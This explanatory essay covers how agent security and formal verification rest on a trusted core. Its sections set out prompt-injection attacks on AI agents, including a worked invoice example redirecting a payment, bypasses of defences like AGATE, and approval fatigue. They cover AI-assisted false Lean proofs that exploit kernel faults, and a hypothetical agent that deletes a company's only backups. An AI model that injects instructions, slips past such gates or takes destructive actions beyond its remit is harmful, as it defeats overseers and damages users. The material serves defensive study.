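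*Trident* (2026) shows that a good score on one set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no added defence, resisted all 909 attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. But 12.9% of attacks succeeded against the same model in ReplanInject, a newer benchmark consisting mostly of tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads.

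Bhattarai and Vu move the decision to allow an action out of the model. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, and an ordinary program allows or denies it according to a policy. A trusted adapter then turns an allowed proposal into a tool call. If the program is correct and every call goes through it, no text can make the system carry out a forbidden action. This guarantee covers only authorisation, so an agent with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one.

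The program also has to check actions in a form that a sensible rule can describe. An agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about screen coordinates would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, because these show what the agent is doing whichever buttons it clicks.

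### Writing the program before reading the data

A fixed list of allowed actions isn't enough, because a hostile email could still trigger anything on the list. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, ties the agent's actions to the user's request:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a program to carry it out.
2. The system runs the program. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, such as the date in an email, a separate quarantined model extracts it.
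3. The system labels each value by its origin. Anything it computes from untrusted data is also untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and blocks the call if it depends on untrusted data in a way the policy forbids.

A hostile email can put a false date into the program, but it can't add a step, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the system opened the email. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that engineers can also analyse such a program with standard security methods.

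In *Trident*'s tests with GPT-4.1, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Even without an attack, CaMeL completed only 42.3% of the AgentDojo tasks, against 82.5% for an agent with no added defence. On ReplanInject, it completed 7.4%.

These figures come from the designers of a competing system, but CaMeL's design explains much of the loss. Across 1,215 ReplanInject runs, some with attacks and some without, CaMeL completed the task in 116. In 574 runs, the policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

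### An invoice with a new account number

Suppose Jane, a user's manager, forwards a caterer's email to the user, who asks an agent to deal with it. The email contains an invoice and a few requests, and the user wants the agent to pay from the team's account. An attacker has inserted a line saying the caterer's bank details have changed. An undefended agent may pay the attacker. CaMeL would block that payment, but it could not complete the task, because it has to write its program before it knows what the email asks for.

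*Trident* works through this example with a design that uses three models. A planner chooses the actions but never reads the email. A data model reads the email but has no permissions. A policy model writes the rules for this task from the user's request, before the data model opens the email. A reference monitor, which is an ordinary program, checks everything the models produce. The payment then goes as follows:

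1. The company's administrator has already set an outer limit. The agent may pay at most $5,000 at a time, and only to one of three vendors on file. The policy model allows a single payment within this limit and leaves the account number blank.
2. The planner sends the data model a form. It asks whether the email contains an invoice and which of the three vendors sent it. The planner sees these two answers. The amount stays sealed, so the planner can pass it to the payment tool but can't read it.
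3. The planner looks up the vendor, and the monitor fills in the account number from the company's own record.
4. The planner proposes the payment. The monitor allows it if the money goes to that account and the amount is within the limit.

If the planner proposes the account number from the email instead, the monitor blocks the payment without asking the user, because the number comes from an untrusted source. It would also block an attempt to send the list of attendees to an outside address.

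These checks do not establish that the invoice is correct. The amount comes from the email, so an attacker who changes $800 to $4,900 can make the team overpay the caterer. The attacker may also mislead the data model about who sent the invoice, and the money then goes to another vendor on file. If the caterer really has changed banks, the agent can't pay the new account until someone updates the vendor record. The system now trusts whoever makes that update, and an attacker who deceives that person will get the money.

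The monitor also limits how much the planner can learn from untrusted text. A question with k possible answers costs log₂ k bits, so the form costs 1 + log₂ 3, or about 2.6 bits. Let β be the number of bits a task may spend on answers, and σ the number it may spend on signals that a step succeeded or failed. With the models' randomness and the user's decisions held fixed, the attacker can choose among at most

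2^(β+σ)

sequences of visible actions. Trident's designers proved this and checked the proof by computer, but the bound is loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would permit about 17 million sequences, and a single bit is enough to do harm if the policy allows a harmful action. The tests set both limits too high to matter, so the results depend on the sealed text, the policies and the user.

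The table shows results under attack with GPT-4.1. FIDES is another system that labels data and hides untrusted values from its planner. When a system asked the user for approval, the request was always granted, which is the worst case.

| System | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
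| No added defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

Trident does not complete the most tasks with every model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 64.4% of the attacked ReplanInject tasks, while FIDES with approvals completed 75.2%. Trident also costs $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject run, against at most $0.045 for an undefended agent. Its designers avoided the newest models, which resist many benchmark attacks. The comparison therefore shows what each design adds to a vulnerable model, not how often current agents fail.

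A system called Progent shows why it matters who writes the policy. A model writes Progent's rules and updates them as tool results arrive, so a hostile email can influence the rules. When every update was approved, between 7.0% and 41.8% of the ReplanInject attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model.

### What agent systems rely on

The user is an important part of Trident's core. In every successful ReplanInject attack, the user received an approval request that showed the attacker's call, so rejecting those requests would have stopped every attack. The agent asked for approval about once per attacked run, and at most 8.8% of these requests showed the attacker's call. In ordinary use attacks will be much rarer. Like the safety operator in Tempe, the user will have to watch for a rare failure, and after approving hundreds of harmless requests may well approve the hostile one too.

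Three other papers list the parts that an agent's security depends on. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks both who authorised an action and where its data came from. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that controls which resources an agent can use, even as the agent acquires new tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) surveys attacks on agents.

| Part | *Trident* | Zhang and colleagues (AGATE) | Zhang (Agent libOS) | Dehghantanha (survey) |
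|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Reference monitor and the administrator's policy | Decision program and the operator's declarations | Runtime managers and provider policies | Programs that validate and pass on tool calls |
| Labels and origins | Store of sealed values, and tools that report senders honestly | Records of where data came from | Labels that the runtime maintains | Index of internal documents |
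| Tools and adapters | Tools that work as specified | Adapters for each agent platform | Providers of files, services and other resources | Sandboxes that run the tools |
| Credentials | Not listed | Not listed | Issuers of permissions | Storage and issue of secrets |
| Host system | Not listed | Interception of calls and access controls | Python interpreter, storage and operating system | Not listed separately |
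| Human approver | User and approval screen | Delivery of genuine approvals | Human operator, and the graphical interface if enabled | Not listed |
| Language model | Outside the core | Outside the core | Outside the core | Model weights and system prompt |

The core may include parts that are missing from a list of its components. Trident's monitor is a Python program, so anyone who controls the operating system underneath could change its decisions. Payment credentials may also be part of the core, because an agent that can read the bank account password may be able to pay without calling the payment tool.

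Of the four, only the survey includes the model in the trusted core, although it also treats the model's output as untrusted. Its list covers any part whose compromise would undermine security in general, whereas the other three concern particular guarantees that a separate program enforces. The model can stay outside the core if the user only needs to know that no money goes to an unlisted account, but it must be inside if the user also needs an accurate summary of the invoice.

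Labels can miss untrusted data or block legitimate actions. AGATE keeps fragments of the text an agent has read and looks for them in later tool calls. This can miss data that the agent has rewritten, and Zhang and colleagues report such a bypass. It also blocks legitimate copying. In six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, the gate denied at least one action. CaMeL's labels follow a value through every computation, so rewriting doesn't remove them, but this also causes CaMeL to block many legitimate calls.

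An approval has to apply to the action the person saw. AGATE ties each approval to the session, an expiry time and the exact arguments of the call, so an agent can't get approval for one payment and then change the recipient.

AGATE works with three existing agent platforms without changes to their code, so whether it can stop an action depends on the platform. If the platform lets AGATE block calls, it can stop a violation before the tool runs, but otherwise it can only record the violation afterward. Even a gate that can block calls may not detect what a tool does once it is running, such as starting another program or triggering an action on a remote service.

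Agent libOS has a similar limit. Zhang warns that a denial shows only that the runtime stopped one particular action, and that the agent may have another way to produce the same effect. Some of the external tools the agent can use run as ordinary programs under the host's account. Such a tool can do whatever that account can do, so it is also in the trusted core.

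## What a correct checker still takes for granted

A proof checker has an easier job than an agent's gate, which has to cover every route by which a tool can act, or a car's monitor, which has to detect the obstacle and brake in time. A proof counts as accepted only if the checker accepts it, so no other route to acceptance exists (premise 1). The checker reads the proof itself instead of a measurement of it (premise 2). It can take hours, and a rejected proof does no harm (premise 3). That leaves premise 4, that the core enforces the property that matters and does so correctly. In 2026 proof checkers had their greatest success, and people also found a series of ways to fool them.

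### Why checking is easier than finding

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding these factors. Anyone can check the multiplication by hand within an hour, without knowing how Cole found the factors.

A proof written out in full is easier to check than to find, because each step must follow from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. If ten moves are possible at each of 50 steps, a blind search has 10⁵⁰ sequences to try, but the checker only has to go through the proof's 50 steps. The proof can therefore come from a neural network that nobody understands, while the program that checks it stays small.

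Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs. It treats a mathematical statement as a type, like "whole number" or "list" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as an expression of that type. One of its rules is

if f : A → B and a : A, then f a : B

In Lean, a function from A to B, applied to an A, gives a B. By the same rule, a proof that A implies B, combined with a proof of A, gives a proof of B. If someone supplies a proof of C instead of A, the types don't match and Lean rejects the expression.

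The kernel is the part of Lean that makes this comparison. People rarely write the full expressions themselves. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the next steps, or leave the whole proof to an AI system. A faulty tactic can waste time, but the kernel should reject any bad proof the tactic produces. The documentation of Rocq, an older proof assistant with a similar design, calls this separation between complex tools and a small trusted checker the de Bruijn criterion.

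AI has made formal proofs much less work to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI agents had written in 11 days.

### How the Riemann proof was accepted

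On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

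Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence: the formal statement is right, the files compile, the code proves that statement and no other, and the proof is valid. People had to judge only the first. The statement fits on one line:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

It was also older than Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have tailored it to that proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that wrote it for Mathlib. Experts in number theory and in Lean have since examined it there.

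Volunteers wrote a file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland exported the full proof as a data file of about 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the independent checker nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and that another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not check the proof because it did not support one kind of definition, but a newer version accepted it. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

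Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the compilation and the main checks on other computers, again without errors, and began a guide for human readers. The guide's draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove, so mathematicians knew the theorem was true before any of them could fully explain why.

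| Trusted part | What a fault could do | Check on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and its definitions | The checker accepts a proof of some other claim | Experts had examined the statement, and two tools matched it |
| Axioms | The proof assumes something false or unproved | The theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Kernel and Lean's logic | A false proof passes | Several independent checkers accepted the proof |
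| Environment in which Lean builds the proof | Hostile code changes the result | The checkers read an exported copy that could not run code |

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A checker can't establish that a formal statement means what its reader thinks it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

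aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

This mistake is fairly harmless because the statement has no valid proof, so somebody will notice the problem. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If the author had accidentally required a to be less than zero, no natural number would qualify, so the statement would be vacuously true and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

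Longer statements are harder to check. In October 2026 Axiom Math, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry. Xena reports that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and that nobody has yet claimed to have checked all the important ones by hand. Those definitions are in the trusted core, however good the kernel is. The best evidence that they are correct is that the proof went through, because if a definition had described one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

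The checked theorem may also cover less than the reader expects. In a collection of results that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could have wrongly concluded that Lean had checked the main theorem.

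### Axioms and the build environment

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, but an author can declare more. The word "sorry", which marks a missing proof, acts as an axiom that can be used to prove anything. Lean's editor displays blue check marks beside a finished theorem even if it relies on an imported result that contains a "sorry". A separate command reveals the gap by listing every axiom that the theorem depends on.

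Calculations can also add axioms. To save time, Lean can run a long calculation as compiled code and accept the answer without checking it, which makes the compiler part of the trusted core. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a proof. The security company had found a fault in the function that extracts parts of text strings. The kernel worked correctly, but Lean had relied on a result from faulty compiled code.

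The build environment matters because tactics are programs, so building someone else's proof runs their code. That code can delete files, alter the computer's memory or change how Lean displays a statement. The remedy is to isolate the build, as the previous section described for other untrusted programs.

### Lean's procedure for untrusted proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit faults in Lean. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the second group. For these it recommends a tool called comparator:

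1. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file in a trusted environment. It contains the statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. The other party submits a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof as data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the statement and every definition behind it match the challenge, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
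5. One or more kernels check the exported proof. A setting called "paranoid" uses several that different people wrote.

The challenge file is written first, so the AI system cannot influence the statement. CaMeL similarly wrote an agent's program before opening the email.

The export step also blocks attacks by code running in the same process as the kernel. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with the help of an OpenAI model, found a kernel fault that let hostile code pass off any statement as proved. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the code had to run in the kernel's process. Comparator's users were safe because their kernels read only the exported data.

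The procedure still relies on Lean's logic, comparator's own code, the sandbox and the people who wrote the challenge file. It also assumes that no false proof can pass every kernel at once, an assumption that failed three days after the release of that fix.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that an AI system had helped to produce. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it.

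According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator and lead developer, the kernel dropped part of the definition of one complicated kind of data type without checking it. Someone could hide a badly formed expression in that part and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

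Comparator alone would not have stopped this proof. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release notes for the fix, warned that the fault also affected Comparator users because the bad definition survived the export.

Nanoda did not share the fault but had a different one, which its developer had fixed a week before the report on Lean's kernel. Kumar's disproof passed the older version of nanoda because that version wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. De Moura reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. An honest proof is very unlikely to run into unrelated mistakes in two checkers, but an adversary can look for both mistakes and build one proof that exploits them.

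The third checker, introduced in *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), was less independent. It is written in Lean itself, and parts of it have been proved correct. Those proofs did not yet cover the part that handles these data types. That part copied the official kernel's method and had the same fault. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the fault.

Some users suggested that Lean should forbid the low-level programming that the disproof relied on. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could get around such a ban by writing the compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject a bad definition regardless of its source.

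More faults were found within weeks, many of them by AI models at OpenAI that were searching for them. Independent checkers caught most of the resulting false proofs, but not all. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes two exploits of one kernel fault and a false proof based on another. Nanoda rejected both exploits but, like Lean's kernel, accepted the false proof. The same release fixed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses while it runs. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could have used that error to prove a contradiction. Nanoda was immune because it does not use Lean's runtime.

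Five days after the disproof, Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, published a critique titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had let through. Several such cases came up in August, though people had built those proofs to test the checkers. His main complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and similar systems start from a few basic axioms and construct complicated data types from them outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction makes a proof fail instead of letting a false one pass. The Collatz fault was in the kind of code that those systems keep out of the kernel, which supports his argument. Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels too.

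*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a correctness proof meant to remove programming mistakes. Claude wrote con-leche under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so any such proof has to assume something from outside that system.

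The official Lean kernel checked this proof, so a fault in the kernel could in principle have let a false proof through. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could also make the running con-leche program differ from the verified one. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. For both programs to accept a false proof, two unrelated compilers or runtimes would probably need to have related faults.

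Outside of tests, nobody seems to have encountered the attack that these precautions guard against. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to.

### Faults around verified programs

Kernels are unusual programs, and most verified software does something more ordinary. In early 2026 a group of AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved its central functions correct. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

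decompress(compress(data)) = data

In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." That is accurate for the property in the theorem. However, a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so a user who wants smaller files relies on something beyond the theorem.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how a programmer tested the verified code in April 2026. The programmer removed the proofs and documentation so that the tester, a Claude agent, would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran the program on about 105 million generated inputs over some 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

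It did find one in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, and it calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes to 23. The program then tries to read a vast amount of data into 23 bytes and overwrites the memory beyond them. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger the error, and every Lean program that handles such data relied on the same code.

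The agent also made lean-zip crash. The part that reads an archive's header takes the size of the contents from the file and reserves that much memory. A tiny file's header can list a size of several exabytes, which makes the program run out of memory. Nobody had written a specification for this part or proved anything about it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had found much the same pattern fifteen years earlier in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared how the resulting executables behaved. They found more than 300 bugs in widely used compilers. They also tested CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. After about six years of processor time, they had not made its latest version produce wrong code, though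 they had done so with every other compiler in the study.

Earlier versions of CompCert produced wrong code because of faults in the compiler's first stage, which its developers had not yet verified. They later extended the proof to cover more of that stage. The proof also relied on a description of the PowerPC processor that did not limit the size of the number one instruction can hold, so CompCert could emit an instruction that does not exist. The compiler still met its specification, and the assembler, an unverified program that runs afterwards, caught the mistake.

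Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, depend on more of their surroundings. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems whose designers had proved them correct. They found 16 faults, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layers of unverified code that connect the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

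The testers also examined the verified code in these studies and found no faults, though testing can't establish that there are none. For anyone building a verified monitor, the testing budget is best spent on the interfaces, the specification and the tools. For a car's monitor, the interfaces include the code that reads the sensor and the code that sends the braking command.

### When the statement describes the world

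CompCert's error with the PowerPC processor was small, and the assembler caught it. A physical system needs a much larger description of its surroundings, and usually no other program can check that description against the actual surroundings.

The proof for the car's monitor relies on a model of how the car moves and brakes. Let M be the set of everything that can happen according to the model while the monitor is running, and let S be the set of outcomes in which the car avoids a collision. The proof establishes

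M ⊆ S

Let W be the set of everything that can really happen. The car is safe if W ⊆ M, because the proof then covers every real outcome. A proof checker can't establish this second condition, because W consists of events on roads, not mathematical objects. Test drives can't prove it either, however many fit the model, though a single drive that the model rules out is enough to refute it. The condition was false for the delivery robot, whose model left out wheel slip.

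An engineer can make W ⊆ M more plausible by letting the model permit more. The threshold of 23.3 m at 15 m/s assumed that the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s². To cover ice, the model might allow for a deceleration of only 1 m/s². The monitor then has to intervene at

3 + 0.06 + 15.6²/2 ≈ 124.7 m

The proof now covers icy roads, but in town the car would hardly move. If the model M permitted everything, no controller would pass. Choosing M therefore means judging which events to guard against, and the proof depends on that judgement.

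Errors in a model are also harder to notice than errors in a mathematical definition. A wrong definition of a group would probably have made Axiom's theorem impossible to prove, but leaving ice out of a model makes the safety theorem easier to prove. If engineers, or an AI system working for them, keep adjusting a model until the proof succeeds, they may well end up with one that omits the danger.

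### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use this kind of proof for powerful AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or the probability of a violation stays below some bound.

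The AI system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands. Other AI systems may help write the world model and find the proof, and people then inspect the world model and the specification. The trusted core consists of the world model, the specification, the verifier, and whatever ensures that the system does only what the proof covers.

Critics think that the world model is the weakest of these parts. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that for most of the dangers people fear from advanced AI, nobody has a model accurate enough to turn such proofs into strong guarantees about the world. To prove that a laboratory machine will never make a substance harmful to people, for example, engineers would need a model of how every substance it could make affects the human body. They would also need accurate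 data about the machine's condition, and someone could still tamper with the machine.

Defenders reply that a world model can leave details open and give ranges instead of exact probabilities, as long as it includes every outcome that matters for safety. Engineers already rely on such cautious models for bridges and aircraft. A system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and fall back to a simpler mode when they disagree, as in simplex. Testing an AI system without an explicit model also relies on an assumption about the world, namely that the system will meet conditions like those in the tests. Writing assumptions down in an explicit model lets other people find the mistakes in them.

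This reply is fairly convincing for balancing an electricity grid, where engineers have good models and can measure most of what matters, but much less so for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because the model would have to predict what those people do with the assistant's advice. A fallback triggered by a wrong prediction helps only if the first wrong prediction does no serious harm.

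The defenders expected AI to make large proofs practical, and the past year's progress in mathematics supports them on that point. But as proofs become easier to produce, people have more definitions to read. Weeks after the classification of finite simple groups was announced, nobody had yet read the 5,600 lines behind it. Readers of a model of a power grid or a hospital would need to know the grid or hospital as well as the mathematics.

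The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. Its 2024 plan had three strands: developing languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs; training AI systems to help with that work; and trying the method on practical problems, such as running energy networks. The programme aimed to build "gatekeepers", each of which would check an AI system's actions in one well-defined field. Within a single field, the engineers who run the equipment can at least identify errors in the world model.

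## Learned models inside the trusted core

Many important properties have no specification that a program could check. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, imagine an AI agent that has to keep a company's database disks less than 80% full. It finds a backup volume at 95%, assumes that a folder called "active" holds unfinished backups, and deletes the contents, which were the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent had permission to run the command, so a fixed rule like the ones that guard an agent's payments would have allowed it. The company wants to know whether the command is harmful, which depends on what the folder is for.

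Designers often give this kind of judgement to another learned model. Waymo's AI-based validation layer plays a similar role in its cars. The property then depends on the reviewing model, so that model is in the trusted core, and the designer needs grounds for relying on it. Those grounds can be a proof about the network, which covers every input in a stated set, or a measurement, which covers inputs like those in the test. They can also be evidence that the model is too weak to deceive anyone, though it could still make mistakes.

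### Proofs about a network

Neural-network verification proves that a network's output has some property for every input in a given set. If the network computes the function f, X is the set of inputs and ψ is the property, the claim is

∀ x ∈ X : ψ(f(x))

Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. They take an image that the network classifies correctly and let X contain every image whose pixel values differ from it by at most a small amount ε. The proof shows that the network gives the correct label to all of these images, which are far too numerous to test one by one.

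Verifiers carry ranges of values through the network. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the results. The simplest method calculates that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so their sum lies between −4 and 4. That range is correct but wider than necessary, because the sum is 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. The simplest method therefore can't prove that the output never exceeds 3, but a method that tracks how y₁ and y₂ depend on the inputs can.

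*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses this example to compare two methods. Both are sound, meaning they never confirm a false property, but they may end without an answer. A complete method keeps splitting the input set into smaller pieces until it has an answer. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, verifying a property is NP-complete. The worst-case running time of every known complete method grows exponentially with the size of the network.

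An annual competition shows how far the tools have come. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 results, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, cover thirteen tools. The networks they had to verify included these:

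| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around a sentence's variants gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice, over ranges of aircraft states |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
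| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change |

The last row shows that the number of parameters is not the only limit. Some of the VGG-16 problems let a single pixel vary, which leaves a much smaller set of inputs to cover.

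Obtaining the guarantees also lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One of them labelled 83.5% of small colour photographs correctly, but a verifier could prove the label robust for only 66.0% when each pixel value could change by 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, the verifier failed to solve 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

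Language models are far beyond this range. Large ones are transformers with billions of parameters, while the largest transformer in the scaling tests of *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had 265,000 and took about 54 seconds per input. The number of possible texts is also a problem, because it grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A verifier therefore needs a set of texts that a compact rule can describe.

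The sentence classifier in the table gets around this by verifying only the last step. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Researchers write variants of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the variants' numbers, and verify that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. But the proof starts from the numbers, so the language model that produces them is still in the trusted core. One of the two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and a new way of asking this may fall outside the box.

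The verifier is also in the core. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner did so once, and an unfinished tool did so 955 times. Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds at every step, which can change the result close to a boundary. The organisers' longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics.

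Verification therefore suits small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning, such as ACAS Xu. Even if it could handle networks of any size, it would not have saved the backups, because nobody can write down ψ for a harmless command.

### Checking a learned certificate while the system runs

The filter that slowed the car gradually needed a barrier function h to mark out a set of safe states. Engineers often can't find one by hand, but they can train a network to act as h. The network certifies safety only if it meets the mathematical conditions for a barrier function, and proving this for every state quickly becomes impractical. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, trained such networks for a simulated satellite that approaches another one. A leading verifier took 50 seconds to check a network with two layers of eight neurons,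 but had produced no result after two hours for one with eight layers of sixteen.

They proposed checking the certificate only where the satellite is about to go. The satellite's state consists of six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, so a grid with ten points along each dimension has a million points. Checking along a single path through the grid may require only about ten.

At each step, the monitor uses the satellite's thrust limits to calculate every state the satellite could reach within a set time. If none of these states is unsafe, the flight continues. Otherwise, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the part of the boundary the satellite could reach. A ReLU network divides the states into regions in which it is linear, so each region needs only a quick test of linear inequalities. If a test fails, a fallback can take over.

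The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average when looking up to 20 seconds ahead, and the controller made a decision every 100 milliseconds. The researchers also tested the monitor on a sixteen-layer certificate that the verifier had already shown to be faulty. From 323 starting points, it found a violation in 5 cases when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. So a faulty certificate can be good enough for part of the space, and a short look ahead may not reveal the fault.

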